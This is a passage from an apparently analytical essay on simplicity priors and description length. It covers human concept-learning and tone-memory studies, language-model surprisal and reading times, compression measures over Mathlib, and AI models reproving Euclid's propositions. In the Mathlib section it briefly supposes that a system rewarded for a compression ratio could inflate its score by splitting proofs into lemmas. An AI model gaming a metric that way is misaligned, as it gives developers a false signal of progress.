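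A brain is also an odd source for a prior, because an adult brain has already learned from a lot of evidence. If the person in the room learned about lightning at school, using that person's brain to judge explanations of lightning counts some of the evidence twice. A newborn's brain would avoid much of this double counting, but a newborn can't follow instructions.

Double counting is less of a problem for a developer who wants to rank finished outputs by how easily people could read them, because the receiver should then have an adult's knowledge. But a machine with that knowledge contains a lot of information about people, which the developer was trying to keep out.

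### Receivers that are not people

The main objection to the fourth position is that a receiver need not be human. In the formula for message length, the receiver is only a set of probabilities, which can describe the world without describing anyone's mind. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay defends the Norse on these grounds, arguing that they would have done badly in life if they had measured simplicity with Turing machines, because their own language "embodies useful bias concerning their environment". The commenter considers English a good choice for the same reason. On this view, the Thor theory is a bad one mainly because it fails when people investigate lightning, not because of its length.

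Machines can also develop a vocabulary from data. Wallace regards a noun such as "cat" as the result of an induction, in which people noticed that many small animals were similar enough to share a name. Wallace and Boulton's program Snob does something similar with tables of measurements, searching for the number and set of classes that give the shortest message. Researchers have used it to distinguish species of fur seals. A receiver that had only those classes would contain hardly any information about biologists, since the classes describe seals.

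Defenders of the fourth position can reply that people still influence such a vocabulary. Somebody decided which features of the seals to measure. The routines in Wallace's educated machine are there because people kept sending them, so they suit the questions people asked. This is true, but the influence may be slight. Any receiver that had to predict masses and forces would probably benefit from multiplication, whoever asked the questions.

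The defenders can also point out that the world contains people, so a vocabulary learned entirely from the world can include concepts about minds. Another commenter notes that the Norse already knew about human beings, so any model of their world had to include angry agents, and Thor required only one more, in the sky. Wallace and Georgeff describe a study in which the hypotheses were about human practices. Alexander Thom had proposed that the builders of the stone circles in the British Isles used a precise unit of length and shapes based on Pythagorean triangles. In 1978 Patrick compared message lengths for some Irish circles and found that a simpler theory of roughly round shapes, with no unit of length, explained them better. A receiver for either message would need some vocabulary for what the builders did, even if no person ever read the message.

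The defenders are right that every description length implies a receiver, because the lengths determine a prior. How much that receiver has to do with people depends on the vocabulary. One test is whether a machine that faced the same problems but had never seen a human explanation would adopt the same terms. Multiplication would probably pass. "Anger" might pass if the problems involved predicting people or animals, but a machine that planned water pipes would have no use for it. Entrenchment can't pass, because it consists of people's past predictions. Exclusive-or would pass in a world with many parity problems, but psychologists would have to determine whether people treat it as a single step or build it from AND, OR and NOT.

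## Which primitives predict what people find simple

Psychologists have tested how hard it is for people to learn yes/no categories and remember sequences, and have compared the results with description lengths in many languages. Categories and sequences with short descriptions tend to be easier for people, even in some languages not designed with people in mind. But how closely description length matches difficulty depends on the primitives, and in some languages a rule that people find very hard has one of the shortest descriptions.

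### Learning to recognise a species

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), the psychologist Jacob Feldman taught 215 people to recognise invented species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in three or four yes/no features, such as whether their nuclei were large or small. A screen showed all the possible amoebas for 10 to 20 seconds, with members of the species at the top and the rest at the bottom. Participants then saw the amoebas one at a time and said whether each one was a member.

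The species followed 41 types of rule, which cover every logically different case with three or four features and two to four amoebas in the smaller group. For each rule, Feldman looked for the shortest formula with AND, OR and NOT, measuring length by the number of times variables occur, as in the parity example. Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. People also did better when the smaller group was the species than when it was the non-members. Together, the two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Among rules with the same number of features and members, formula length explained 37% to 98% of it.

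Feldman's description lengths depend on the choice of primitives. This weakens Feldman's conclusion that difficulty reflects "intrinsic mathematical complexity" and not a uniquely human bias, which would otherwise suggest that a developer could make a language both neutral and readable.

Six of the rules come from a 1961 study by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins. The objects have three features, a, b and c, and each rule puts four of the eight possible objects in the category. People find type I the easiest, followed by type II. Types III, IV and V are about equally hard, and type VI is the hardest.

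| Type | Rule | Feldman's length | Shortest length with AND, OR, NOT | Exclusive-or as a primitive | Each exclusive-or adds 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b match | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| III | If c is yes, b is no; otherwise a is no | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | At most one feature is yes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| V | a is yes exactly when b and c both are | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
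| VI | An even number of features are yes | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 |

Feldman's lengths match the human order perfectly, but two of them are too long because he shortened formulas with techniques such as factoring, which can miss the shortest version. Type III needs only four occurrences of variables, in "(NOT a AND NOT c) OR (NOT b AND c)". Type IV needs five, in "(NOT a AND NOT b) OR (NOT c AND (NOT a OR NOT b))". With the correct lengths, type III ties with type II, although people find type II easier. Type VI is still the longest by a wide margin.

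Type VI is three-variable parity with the answers reversed. If exclusive-or is a primitive, the length of type VI falls from 10 to 3, which makes it shorter than types III and IV. Ranking the six rules by length in that language would place type VI among the simpler ones, although people find it the hardest.

This doesn't prove that people lack exclusive-or, because they may have it but find it hard to use. The last column of the table adds 1.5 to the length for every exclusive-or in a formula, which restores the human order, with types III, IV and V close together and type VI last. Any added length between 1 and 2 has the same effect, but the only reason to choose a value in that range is that it matches how people perform.

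### Inferring primitives from people's guesses

In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) used the fact that description length depends on the choice of primitives as an experimental tool. They argue that exclusive-or isn't objectively more complex than ordinary "or". If people find it harder, that is evidence about which primitives they use.

In one experiment, 1,596 people recruited online tried to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. The experiment used 108 meanings, ranging from "blue" to "the same shape as a blue object". For each meaning they attempted, participants saw up to 25 sets of one to five objects that varied in colour, shape and size. They guessed which objects in each set were wudsy, then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen.

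The researchers then simulated a learner that gives more weight to rules that are short and fit the answers so far. Each primitive has a probability, and less probable primitives add more to a rule's length. For each set of primitives, they adjusted these probabilities, along with settings for memory and noise, to match people's guesses on one sequence of objects per meaning. They then tested the simulation on people's guesses about a second sequence.

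The table gives results for the meanings that need only simple logic. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the simulation assigned to people's guesses, and the second column shows how far each version's score is below the best.

| Primitives | Points below the best score | Variation in individual guesses explained | Variation in average difficulty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT, "implies", "if and only if" | 0 | 88% | 60% |
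| AND, OR, NOT, "if and only if" | 8 | 88% | 64% |
| AND, OR, NOT | 130 | 87% | 70% |
| NAND only | 519 | 84% | 61% |
| NOR only | 563 | 85% | 58% |
| All five in the first row, but no preference for short rules | 2,825 | 77% | 6% |

The richest set of primitives best predicted what people find simple, although it contains more primitives than it needs. Its lead was small, and it was not statistically distinguishable from AND, OR and NOT alone. It predicted clearly better than NAND or NOR (which is true only when both inputs are false), even though either of these can express every rule in simple logic.

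"If and only if" is exclusive-or with the answers reversed, so a language that includes it can express exclusive-or briefly. Piantadosi and colleagues found that including it helped mainly with meanings such as "circle or blue, but not both", and that even there the improvement was not very large. The evidence that people treat exclusive-or as a single step is therefore weak.

Dropping the preference for short rules lowered the score more than five times as much as switching to NAND did. So brevity predicts human difficulty in several logical languages, including one that seems unnatural to people. But the researchers fitted the probabilities in every version to human guesses, and every version had the same colours, shapes and sizes as primitives. None replaced "blue" and "green" with something like "blue if it's a circle and green otherwise", which would test Goodman's worry about grue more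 closely.

For the full set of meanings, the researchers compared 16 combinations of further primitives. The best one added "there exists", "for all" and "at most one". People again seem to have a redundant vocabulary, since "at most one" can be defined from the other two. Adding primitives about properties, such as "there is a colour that...", made the predictions worse in every combination.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave the same task to language models, which have no logical primitives built in. They report that the models fit the human data at least as well as the simulated learner did. They also had GPT-4 state the rule behind its answers. Its rules mostly used "and", "or" and "not", and it didn't closely approximate any of the three exclusive-or rules. Loo and colleagues ask whether people, too, only approximate exclusive-or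 with simpler operations.

Asking people hasn't settled which primitives they use. Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants what "wudsy" meant, but the answers were often ambiguous. For example, people wrote "tallest" both when the object had to be taller than all the others and when it could tie for tallest. A set of primitives may therefore predict people's mistakes without being the set people use.

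### Remembering sequences of tones

Memory experiments test a different language, with primitives for repetition instead of logic. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) repeatedly played people a sequence made up of two tones, A and B, and then asked them to detect when one tone had changed.

The language has two basic instructions, "stay" and "change". A description can repeat them and nest one repetition inside another. AABAAB, for example, is two repetitions of a pattern that contains a repetition. A description's length depends on the number of instructions and the number of digits needed to write how often they repeat. Eight As followed by eight Bs therefore has the same length as A and B alternating for sixteen tones, and people did about equally well on both.

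The correlation between description length and performance was 0.98 for ten sequences of sixteen tones, 0.63 for sequences of twelve, and 0.62 for sequences of eight. For six tones, description length had no detectable effect once the researchers left out AAAAAA, probably because people can remember six tones as a plain list without compressing them.

People also don't always find the shortest description. The shortest one for ABBAAB divides it into AB, BA and AB, which splits the pairs BB and AA. After seeing the results, Planton and colleagues tried a version of the language that keeps runs of the same tone together, and it predicted performance better. The change is plausible, but it also fits the language more closely to the performance it was meant to predict.

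How researchers measure simplicity also matters, because what people rate as complex isn't always hard for them to remember. When participants rated the complexity of twelve-tone sequences, description length correlated with their ratings at 0.61. The number of symmetrical stretches within each sequence had a stronger correlation, with an absolute value of 0.85.

Other studies support the general idea that people compress what they remember. One is *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* (Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues, 2023). Another, *Two types of motifs enhance human recall and generalization of long sequences*, reports that two kinds of abstract pattern helped people recall long sequences and deal with new ones.

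These findings don't identify a neutral language, because researchers usually choose primitives that have already helped explain human behaviour. Planton and colleagues adapted theirs from a language they had developed to explain how people remember positions on an octagon. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* models children's answers as programs built from operations such as "repeat" and "reverse", which the researchers based on earlier models of human behaviour.

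### Language models as reference languages

A language model can also serve as a reference language, and nobody has to choose its primitives by hand. The model gives a probability to each possible next word in a text. As in Wallace's two-part messages, a word's code length is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, and a text's code length is the sum over its words. Psychologists call a single word's code length its *surprisal*.

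Training adjusts the model to give short codes to a huge amount of human writing. People usually write for readers, so they leave out what readers already know and prefer familiar words. The model's probabilities come to reflect these habits, so a text gets a short code when it resembles what a person would have written. The probabilities therefore contain implicit information about the readers people write for.

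For example, suppose someone renames the variables in a Lean proof from n and h to q7 and zz. The token count that Gu and colleagues used to shorten proofs stays the same, since it ignores the length of names. But the proof's code length under a language model would almost certainly rise, even though the mathematics is the same, because mathematicians rarely use such names.

A short code indicates what people are likely to write, which may not be what they understand. Researchers have tested the connection with reading times, because people tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal. Until about 2020, studies generally found that models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better.

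Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite. In each of the three model families they tested, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and the fit got steadily worse as the models grew. They compared 17 models in all, the largest with about 500 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories and from the eye movements of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials.

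The larger models especially underestimated the time people spent on names, and on nouns and adjectives generally. Oh and Schuler suggest that this is because these models have learned facts and phrases from far more text than any person has read. Suppose a story gives a little-known chemist's first name and then the surname. A large model trained on text containing the name might give the surname a probability of 1/2, or 1 bit. A reader who has never heard of the chemist might give it 1/1,024, or 10 bits.

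The amount of training matters as well as model size. A follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best ...* (2023), found that most models of a contemporary size matched reading times best after about two billion tokens of training text. Further training made them better at predicting text, but their match to reading times got worse.

Later studies have mostly confirmed this pattern. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rejects the explanation that the models had seen the test texts during training. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding to brain scans. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), the models that best predict reading time behave like n-gram models, which use only the last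 few words. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (October 2026) still questions whether even larger models are suitable for studying how people read.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) defends large models with evidence from inside the network as well as from its final predictions. Even if this defense is right, it doesn't help a developer who ranks outputs by ordinary code length, because code length is calculated from the final predictions.

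A more powerful model gives human writing shorter codes on average, but beyond a certain point its predictions move away from those of human readers. Better compression therefore may not lead to better readability, and a weaker model may be better for judging what people will find easy to read. Reading time is only a rough guide to understanding, though, since someone can read every word of a proof quickly without following it. The evidence also comes from stories and newspaper articles, where a reader rarely has to check an argument.

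### Languages that no one fitted to people

Planton and colleagues compared their stay-and-change language with a measure that Soler-Toscano and colleagues had developed from the outputs of small Turing machines, without fitting it to people. On sequences of six, eight and twelve tones, the stay-and-change language predicted people's performance much better. The two models differed by 51 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models, where a difference of ten is already large. Both models took into account how often one tone followed another.

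The Turing-machine measure predicted people's performance less well than the stay-and-change language, partly because it rises steeply with the number of tones. It gives every six-tone sequence a complexity of about 14 to 16, and every twelve-tone sequence about 31 to 35. But people did slightly better on AAAAAABBBBBB than on ABAAAB, which is half as long. Sequence length isn't the whole explanation, since the stay-and-change language also did best when the researchers compared only eight-tone sequences.

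When formulas are built only from NAND, the shorter one can be harder for people. "Not both circle and blue" takes a single NAND and has length 2. "Circle and blue" has length 4, because it combines two copies of that NAND, but people were more accurate with it. Some of that difference may come from how often each rule is true, a problem Piantadosi and colleagues warn of in comparisons of raw accuracy. Still, a system that favored short NAND formulas would choose the rule that people got wrong more often.

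A language designed only to keep messages short could be even stranger. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* describes a hypothetical language with one word for a cat's head and a dog's head together, and another for their two bodies. According to the paper, optimal codes, which give the most common messages the shortest names, aren't expected to have the systematic structure of human language. Someone who knows the words "cat" and "dog" can understand a new sentence about both, which isn't possible in a code that gives every message its own arbitrary name.

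A developer who measures brevity in an unfitted language can still expect some benefit from obvious savings, such as cutting a redundant step from a proof. There is much less reason to trust such a language when two outputs use different operations, as the rules of types III and VI do. The evidence also comes from rules and sequences that fit on one line, so it can't establish how well brevity predicts the difficulty of a long proof.

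Readers could test whether short outputs in a particular language are easier to follow. If the results were poor, the developer could change the primitives or their code lengths and test again, but each change would fit the language more closely to people.

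## How much of a short proof is stored in the library

The rules and tone sequences in the psychological experiments are short even without prior definitions, but a modern proof is usually short only because it cites theorems that others have already proved and named. As Aryal explains, the logician Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1935 that a mechanical procedure can remove every lemma from a proof in standard first-order logic, though the resulting proof may be vastly longer.

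In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured how long the contents of Mathlib would be if every named item were written out in full. They argue that the mathematics people discover and value stands out from the rest of formal mathematics because nested definitions, lemmas and theorems can shorten it so much. If they are right, a machine might recognise valuable mathematics by comparing lengths, without any information about people. But the lengths depend on which items people chose to name.

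### Measuring Mathlib

Aksenov and colleagues turned the October 2025 version of Mathlib into a graph. Each definition, lemma or theorem is a point, with an arrow to every item it refers to. Each arrow records the number of references. The graph ignores the order of the references, so two different arguments look identical if they use the same lemmas the same number of times. About sixty pairs of items referred to each other, and merging each pair into one point left 463,661 points.

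The primitives are a symbol for types and the contents of Lean's core library, such as "and", lists and the natural numbers. The lemma "if A and B, then B" refers to primitives seven times, so its unwrapped length is 7. An item that cites this lemma twice and a primitive once has unwrapped length 2 × 7 + 1 = 15. An item's *depth* is the length of the longest chain of references from it down to the primitives. The lemma has depth 1, and the item that cites it has depth 2.

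Wrapped length is the number of tokens in the Lean source. Aksenov and colleagues chose this count because a one-word command for automatic simplification can generate many internal references. The choice is reasonable, but the gap between wrapped and unwrapped length then reflects Lean's automation as well as its library. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, found that 74.2% of the links between items never appear in the source. When someone writes a + 0 = a, for example, Lean automatically adds references to general definitions of addition and of numerals.

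The median wrapped length stays at roughly 50 to 120 tokens from the bottom of the library to a depth of about 300, while unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer. The largest item, a theorem in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10^104 primitives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, a companion essay by Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), reports that the theorem's written proof takes about 600 lines.

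Longer items also tend to expand more, by a factor of about 1.3 for each extra token, but some of the shortest are exceptions. One fact about vector bundles takes 7 tokens and expands to 10^48 primitives, and the statement that zero is an infinitesimal number takes 8 tokens and expands to 3.6 × 10^31.

These numbers don't measure how much information Mathlib contains, because full expansion copies out a lemma every time something cites it. If each of 300 items cites the previous one twice, the last has an unwrapped length of 2^300, or about 10^90, even though all 300 definitions would fit on a few pages.

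### Tallies and strings

To explain the pattern, Aksenov and colleagues compare Mathlib with two simple algebraic systems, called monoids, whose only operation is combining things. In the *free abelian monoid*, order doesn't matter, so an object is a count of each ingredient, like a handful of coins. In the *free monoid*, order matters, so an object is a string of letters. In either system, you can name a combination and then use the name as a single symbol.

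Place notation shows how well this works for counts. Written as a tally, 999,999 takes 999,999 strokes. With names for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, it takes nine of each name and nine strokes, or 54 symbols, and no smaller number takes more. Adding a name for 1,000,000 covers every number below ten million with at most nine more symbols. The range therefore grows exponentially with the number of symbols, and only a few names are needed.

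Strings don't allow such savings, because there are too many of them. Suppose a language for strings over a two-letter alphabet has a thousand symbols, including the letters and the names of strings. Descriptions of up to s symbols can express fewer than 1,024^s strings. But there are 2^(10s) = 1,024^s strings of length 10s, so at least one of them needs more than s symbols. A thousand symbols therefore can't guarantee even a tenfold saving. Aksenov and colleagues prove that the guaranteed saving stays within a constant factor even if the number of names of each length grows as a fixed power of that length. Their construction that does better uses a number of names that grows exponentially.

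The systems also predict different patterns among the named items.

| System | Unwrapped length as depth increases | Wrapped length as depth increases |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | About doubles per layer | Roughly flat |
| Counts, with powers of ten named | Grows tenfold per layer | Flat |
| Strings, with few names | Almost no layers | Almost no layers |
| Strings, with exponentially many names | Grows exponentially | Grows as the square of depth |

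Mathlib looks most like place notation, though the match isn't perfect. Every power of ten has a definition of the same length, so the named numbers don't include longer items that expand more. Ordinary numbers do, and Aksenov and colleagues suggest that Mathlib contains a mixture of named and ordinary numbers' counterparts. Naming every square number would also keep definitions flat in length, because any whole number is the sum of at most four squares and so needs at most four symbols. But covering the numbers up to a million would take about a thousand names, and Aksenov and colleagues prefer the comparison with powers of ten because it needs so few.

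The evidence against strings is weaker than the table suggests. Named strings rarely contain one another if the names are spread thinly without regard to nesting, but people can choose names that nest. If someone names aa, aaaa, aaaaaaaa and so on, each definition is two copies of the previous name. Wrapped length stays at 2 while unwrapped length doubles with each layer, much as in Mathlib. This is compatible with the main conclusion of Aksenov and colleagues, that human mathematics is a thin, orderly part of a much larger space, since strings of a single letter are just tallies. But it means the doubling could come from how contributors build on named results, whatever the rest of mathematics is like.

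Worthless mathematics can have the same pattern. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a machine that starts with a few statements and, at each layer, joins every pair from the layer below with AND. The unwrapped length doubles with each layer, although each new statement joins only two named ones. They call this example silly and use it to illustrate how little of what a machine could derive would be worth reporting.

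### Compressibility as a measure of interest

Aksenov and colleagues nevertheless propose two compression ratios to guide AI systems that explore mathematics. *Reductive compression* is an item's unwrapped length divided by its wrapped length, counting both the statement and the proof. It is high where definitions save a lot of space. *Deductive compression* is the wrapped length of the proof divided by the wrapped length of the statement. It is high for theorems that are easy to state and hard to prove, and Aksenov and colleagues expect a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem to be an example.

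Both ratios can be high for uninteresting items. The 7-token fact about vector bundles has a reductive compression of more than 10^47, but Aksenov and colleagues call it an abbreviation and say that abbreviations contribute little compression of their own. The statement that zero is infinitesimal scores about 4 × 10^30. Both scores are high because of the definitions the items cite.

A different trick can inflate deductive compression. For any number k, there is a theorem that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. Some enormous values of k have very short descriptions, so the theorem can be short. But any proof of it in a sufficiently rich, consistent system must be at least about the square root of k symbols long, so the ratio of proof length to theorem length is gigantic. Aksenov and colleagues concede that few people would find these theorems individually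 interesting.

Aksenov and colleagues' remedy borrows from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. An imaginary reader usually moves from an item in the library to one it cites, but sometimes jumps to another item, favoring those with high ratios. The items visited most often rank highest. This rewards results that support other highly compressed results, but the reader may spend most of the time on Lean's basic machinery. In Li and colleagues' graph, the fact that everything equals itself is the second most cited item, with 69,580 citations, while the Chinese remainder theorem isn't in the top hundred. Aksenov and colleagues expect that the chance of jumping would need tuning to prevent this.

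The numbers also depend on where the expansion stops. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) expanded Lean's core library as well. Its version of unwrapped length per token ranges from 2^16 to 2^229 across Mathlib's 26 areas, which is as much variation as it found between whole libraries. A factor of 2^213 is too large to be a plausible measure of how much more interesting one area of mathematics is than another. A machine guided by the raw ratio would mainly learn to work in the areas with the deepest layers.

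### Theorems that mathematicians single out

Aksenov and colleagues leave a systematic comparison with human judgments to later work. Gangloff (2026) makes a partial comparison in *What makes a theorem interesting?* Gangloff identified the Mathlib theorems that contributors mark as main results, that appear on lists such as "100 theorems", or that have a name such as "Fermat's little theorem". Gangloff then tested how often a measure ranks one of these theorems above another theorem from the same area, where guessing would succeed half the time.

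| Measure | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof divided by length of statement | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| Height of the chain of results below the theorem | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| All features available once the theorem has a proof | 78% | 83% | 83% |

The first measure closely resembles deductive compression, and it contains information about what mathematicians value. But a combination of features does clearly better, and Gangloff concludes that interest "does not reduce to any single feature". For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines, while a routine calculation can need a long proof for a short statement. Adding measures of how often later results use a theorem made almost no difference, which is discouraging for the PageRank proposal.

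The features available when someone writes a definition identified Mathlib's main definitions only 61% of the time, while measures of later use identified them 68% of the time. In Gangloff's test on the history of Mathlib, the form of a definition also didn't predict its use. This is a problem for a system that has to decide which new concepts to name.

Some of these preferences also appear in two other formal libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, where theorems on curated lists tend to have proofs that are long for their statements and to rest on long chains of earlier results. This makes it less likely that the preferences are peculiar to Lean's community. However, Gangloff regards agreement among mathematicians as evidence only of shared judgment, because they may have learned to value the same things.

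### Whose names they are

The best argument that compressibility is more than a human preference is that any reasoner has limited time. Most true statements probably have no short proof in any vocabulary. For example, proving that no assignment of true or false to the variables makes a large, patternless logical formula true may require checking essentially every assignment, and complexity theorists doubt that clever definitions could avoid this. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that even a machine a billion times faster than people would have to keep to the compressible parts of mathematics, because it couldn't handle a proof with 10^104 steps.

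This is a good reason to expect machines to use definitions, but it doesn't determine which ones. Each named item takes up memory and adds an option at every step of a search. With 10 options at each step, a brute-force search for a 20-step proof covers about 10^20 possibilities. Adding two names that halve the number of steps reduces the possibilities to 12^10, or about 60 billion. Adding a thousand useless names increases them to 1,010^20. Names that help one reasoner can therefore hinder another with less memory or a weaker search method. Barkeshli and colleagues expect different reasoners to find different abstractions useful, and they note that formal libraries already contain many definitions and proofs that people find trivial.

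Mathlib's contributors chose which steps to make into named lemmas, and those choices affect a theorem's reductive compression, the ratio of its unwrapped length to its length as written. Suppose a 60-token theorem contains a 50-token step. Moving that step into a named lemma shortens the theorem to about 11 tokens but leaves its unwrapped length unchanged, so the ratio rises more than fivefold even though the mathematics is the same. A system rewarded for this ratio could raise its score just by splitting up its proofs.

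The wrapped length may also be nearly constant because of how people think and write. Aksenov and colleagues expect authors to split long items into modules, and say that compressible mathematics "suits our minds". Li and colleagues suggest that the number of results a proof cites stays bounded because people can handle only so many at once. A machine with a larger working memory might write much longer items and name fewer of them.

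Aksenov and colleagues use Mathlib as a proxy for human mathematics, but acknowledge that Lean and its contributors partly shape its structure. They don't claim to know which of its names contribute most to compression, and they call finding the right set of names a deep open problem. When they counted only definition-like items as names, they found little compression, so named theorems and lemmas seem to provide most of it.

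The choice of formal system is a further difficulty, because the invariance theorem applies to the shortest programs but not to proofs. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that two systems can prove the same statements even though, in some cases, translating proofs from one system to the other makes their length grow faster than any computable function. What is compressible in one system may therefore not be compressible in another.

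Barkeshli and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a theorem might be important. It could have a special place in the network of all provable statements, it could have a special place only in the part that people have explored, or it could matter because of human interests. Measurements on Mathlib can't distinguish the first reason from the second, because Mathlib covers only mathematics that people chose to formalise.

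### Free, charged and absent libraries

How much these human choices affect a rule of brevity depends on whether the rule counts the library. The proof of the algebraic geometry theorem, an extreme case, is about 600 lines long if the rule doesn't count Mathlib. If the rule counts each cited definition and theorem once, the total can't exceed the size of the whole library, which Asher and Pellegrino put at about 2.4 million lines in a later version. Without a library, the proof is about 10^104 primitives long.

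The three rules can also rank proofs differently. Suppose proof A takes 40 tokens but relies on 5,000 tokens of library material, while proof B takes 300 tokens and relies on 200.

| Rule | Proof A | Proof B |
|---|---|---|
| Free library | 40 | 300 |
| Charged library, one proof | 5,040 | 500 |
| Charged library, a hundred similar proofs | 9,000 | 30,200 |
| No library | 10^20 | 10^6 |

Leaving the library out of the length count favours A, because A relies on work already stored there. This suits a developer who wants proofs for readers who know Mathlib. But it also makes proofs look simpler in areas that contributors have developed more, even if the mathematics itself is no simpler.

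Scoring without a library removes the contributors' names, but not the primitives of Lean's core library. It is hardly usable for advanced mathematics because it penalises the kind of reuse that makes long arguments manageable. A proof that cites the 7-token fact about vector bundles gets a length of at least 10^48, so any proof that avoids the fact and fits in a computer's memory would count as shorter, even if it ran to millions of pages.

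One compromise is to count the length of the library as well as the length of the proof. An earlier account of mathematical value, *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024), is based on this idea. It proposes that a good collection of theorems is small but puts many provable statements within a few steps. Joining a hundred theorems into one with AND doesn't improve the collection, because the result is about as long as the hundred together. Adding an ugly variant of a known theorem doesn't improve it either, unless the variant is shorter or helps to prove more.

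Bengio and Whitammer want an objective that doesn't need humans to label what is interesting. But nobody can calculate how well a collection covers all provable statements, so a working system needs a sample of them. They suggest, among other things, testing a learner on unseen parts of Mathlib or on statements chosen for their teaching value. They also think that training first on theorems people find interesting is probably a good idea. Each of these would reintroduce human choices. A random sample would avoid that, but it would probably consist mostly of statements that nobody wants to prove.

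Other researchers have made the charge exact. In *Direct cognition problem* (2026), a program adds a definition to its dictionary only if this shortens the total. If a fragment of b symbols occurs r times, naming it saves

(r − 1)(b − 1) − 2

symbols. Naming a ten-symbol fragment that occurs once loses two symbols, while naming one that occurs twice saves seven and naming one that occurs a hundred times saves 889. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) uses a similar formula to choose lemmas from a large set of proofs. *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (2025) does much the same for tactics, the commands that carry out steps of a proof, and selects those that most reduce the size of a collection of proofs.

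With these rules, nobody has to decide that a concept is natural or worth naming. A definition is kept only if using it saves more length than stating it adds, which fits Gangloff's finding that the value of definitions shows mainly in their use. The remaining human influence comes mostly from the collection of proofs that the program compresses. If those proofs come from Mathlib, the repeated fragments will often be ones that its contributors found useful, and the program may reconstruct much of their vocabulary without being given the names.

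## Whether AI-written proofs use the definitions people use

A capable prover that can choose what to define and cite is more informative than a program that compresses Mathlib. Four studies from the second half of 2026 compare AI-written proofs or libraries with human ones, or examine the definitions an AI system supplied. The AI systems rely less than people do on shared, named results, but most of the concepts in their proofs are human ones.

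### Euclid's propositions, proved again

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. (This is a different team from the one that mapped the links in Mathlib.) Each proof could cite any earlier proposition and Euclid's definitions, postulates and common notions (general principles about equality and size). For each proposition, the models received the statement and a list of what they could cite, but not the human proof. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole work three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The human proofs and citations came from Thomas Heath's English translation.

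The researchers measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of items that both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. Two proofs that cite four items each and share two have an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33. The average overlap was about 0.68 between proofs from two Opus runs and 0.37 between Opus's proofs and Heath's. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, common notions and postulates, compared with 13% of Heath's.

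The overlap figures overstate the difference between the two styles. The 0.68 compares a model with itself, and a mathematician who proved the same proposition three times would probably repeat many citations too, though Li and colleagues report that different models generally overlap more with one another than with Heath. Opus also cites nearly twice as many items as Heath, so even if it cited everything in Heath's proofs, the overlap would typically be only about 0.53.

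Dividing each author's total citations by the 465 propositions gives these averages:

| Author | Citations per proof | To earlier theorems | To definitions, common notions and postulates | Words per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 314 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 568 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.5 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 702 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 375 |

The models cite more theorems than Heath does, so the rise from 13% to 40% comes from added references to the foundations. Some of these references only make explicit what Heath leaves unstated, because the instructions told the models to list every item they used, while Heath's text often doesn't mention when it uses a postulate or common notion. An AI judge, whose verdicts two of the researchers partly checked, found that 68% of Opus's proofs followed the same line of argument as Heath's but cited it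 in finer or coarser detail. Another 5% cited exactly the same items, and 27% took a different route. Fable took a different route in 7% of its proofs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 35%.

The models also reached further back in the *Elements* when the researchers counted only citations of theorems, so bookkeeping doesn't explain the whole difference. But even where Opus took a different route, Heath's citations depend on an average of 47% of the items that Opus cited and Heath didn't.

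Proposition 18 of Book V is an extreme case, because its human and AI proofs have no citations in common. The proposition is that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. The human proof is by contradiction and cites three earlier theorems about ratios. The AI proof works directly from Euclid's definition of proportion, under which a is to b as c is to d if, for all whole numbers m and n, comparing ma with nb gives the same result (greater, equal or less) as comparing mc with nd.

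A direct proof from this definition can be short. We have to compare m(a + b) with nb. If n is greater than m, this is the same as comparing ma with (n − m)b, and the comparison gives the same result for c and d because the original ratios are equal. If n is not greater than m, then m(a + b) is larger than nb, and likewise m(c + d) is larger than nd. Some readers might prefer this argument to Euclid's, so citing fewer established theorems doesn't always make a proof harder to follow.

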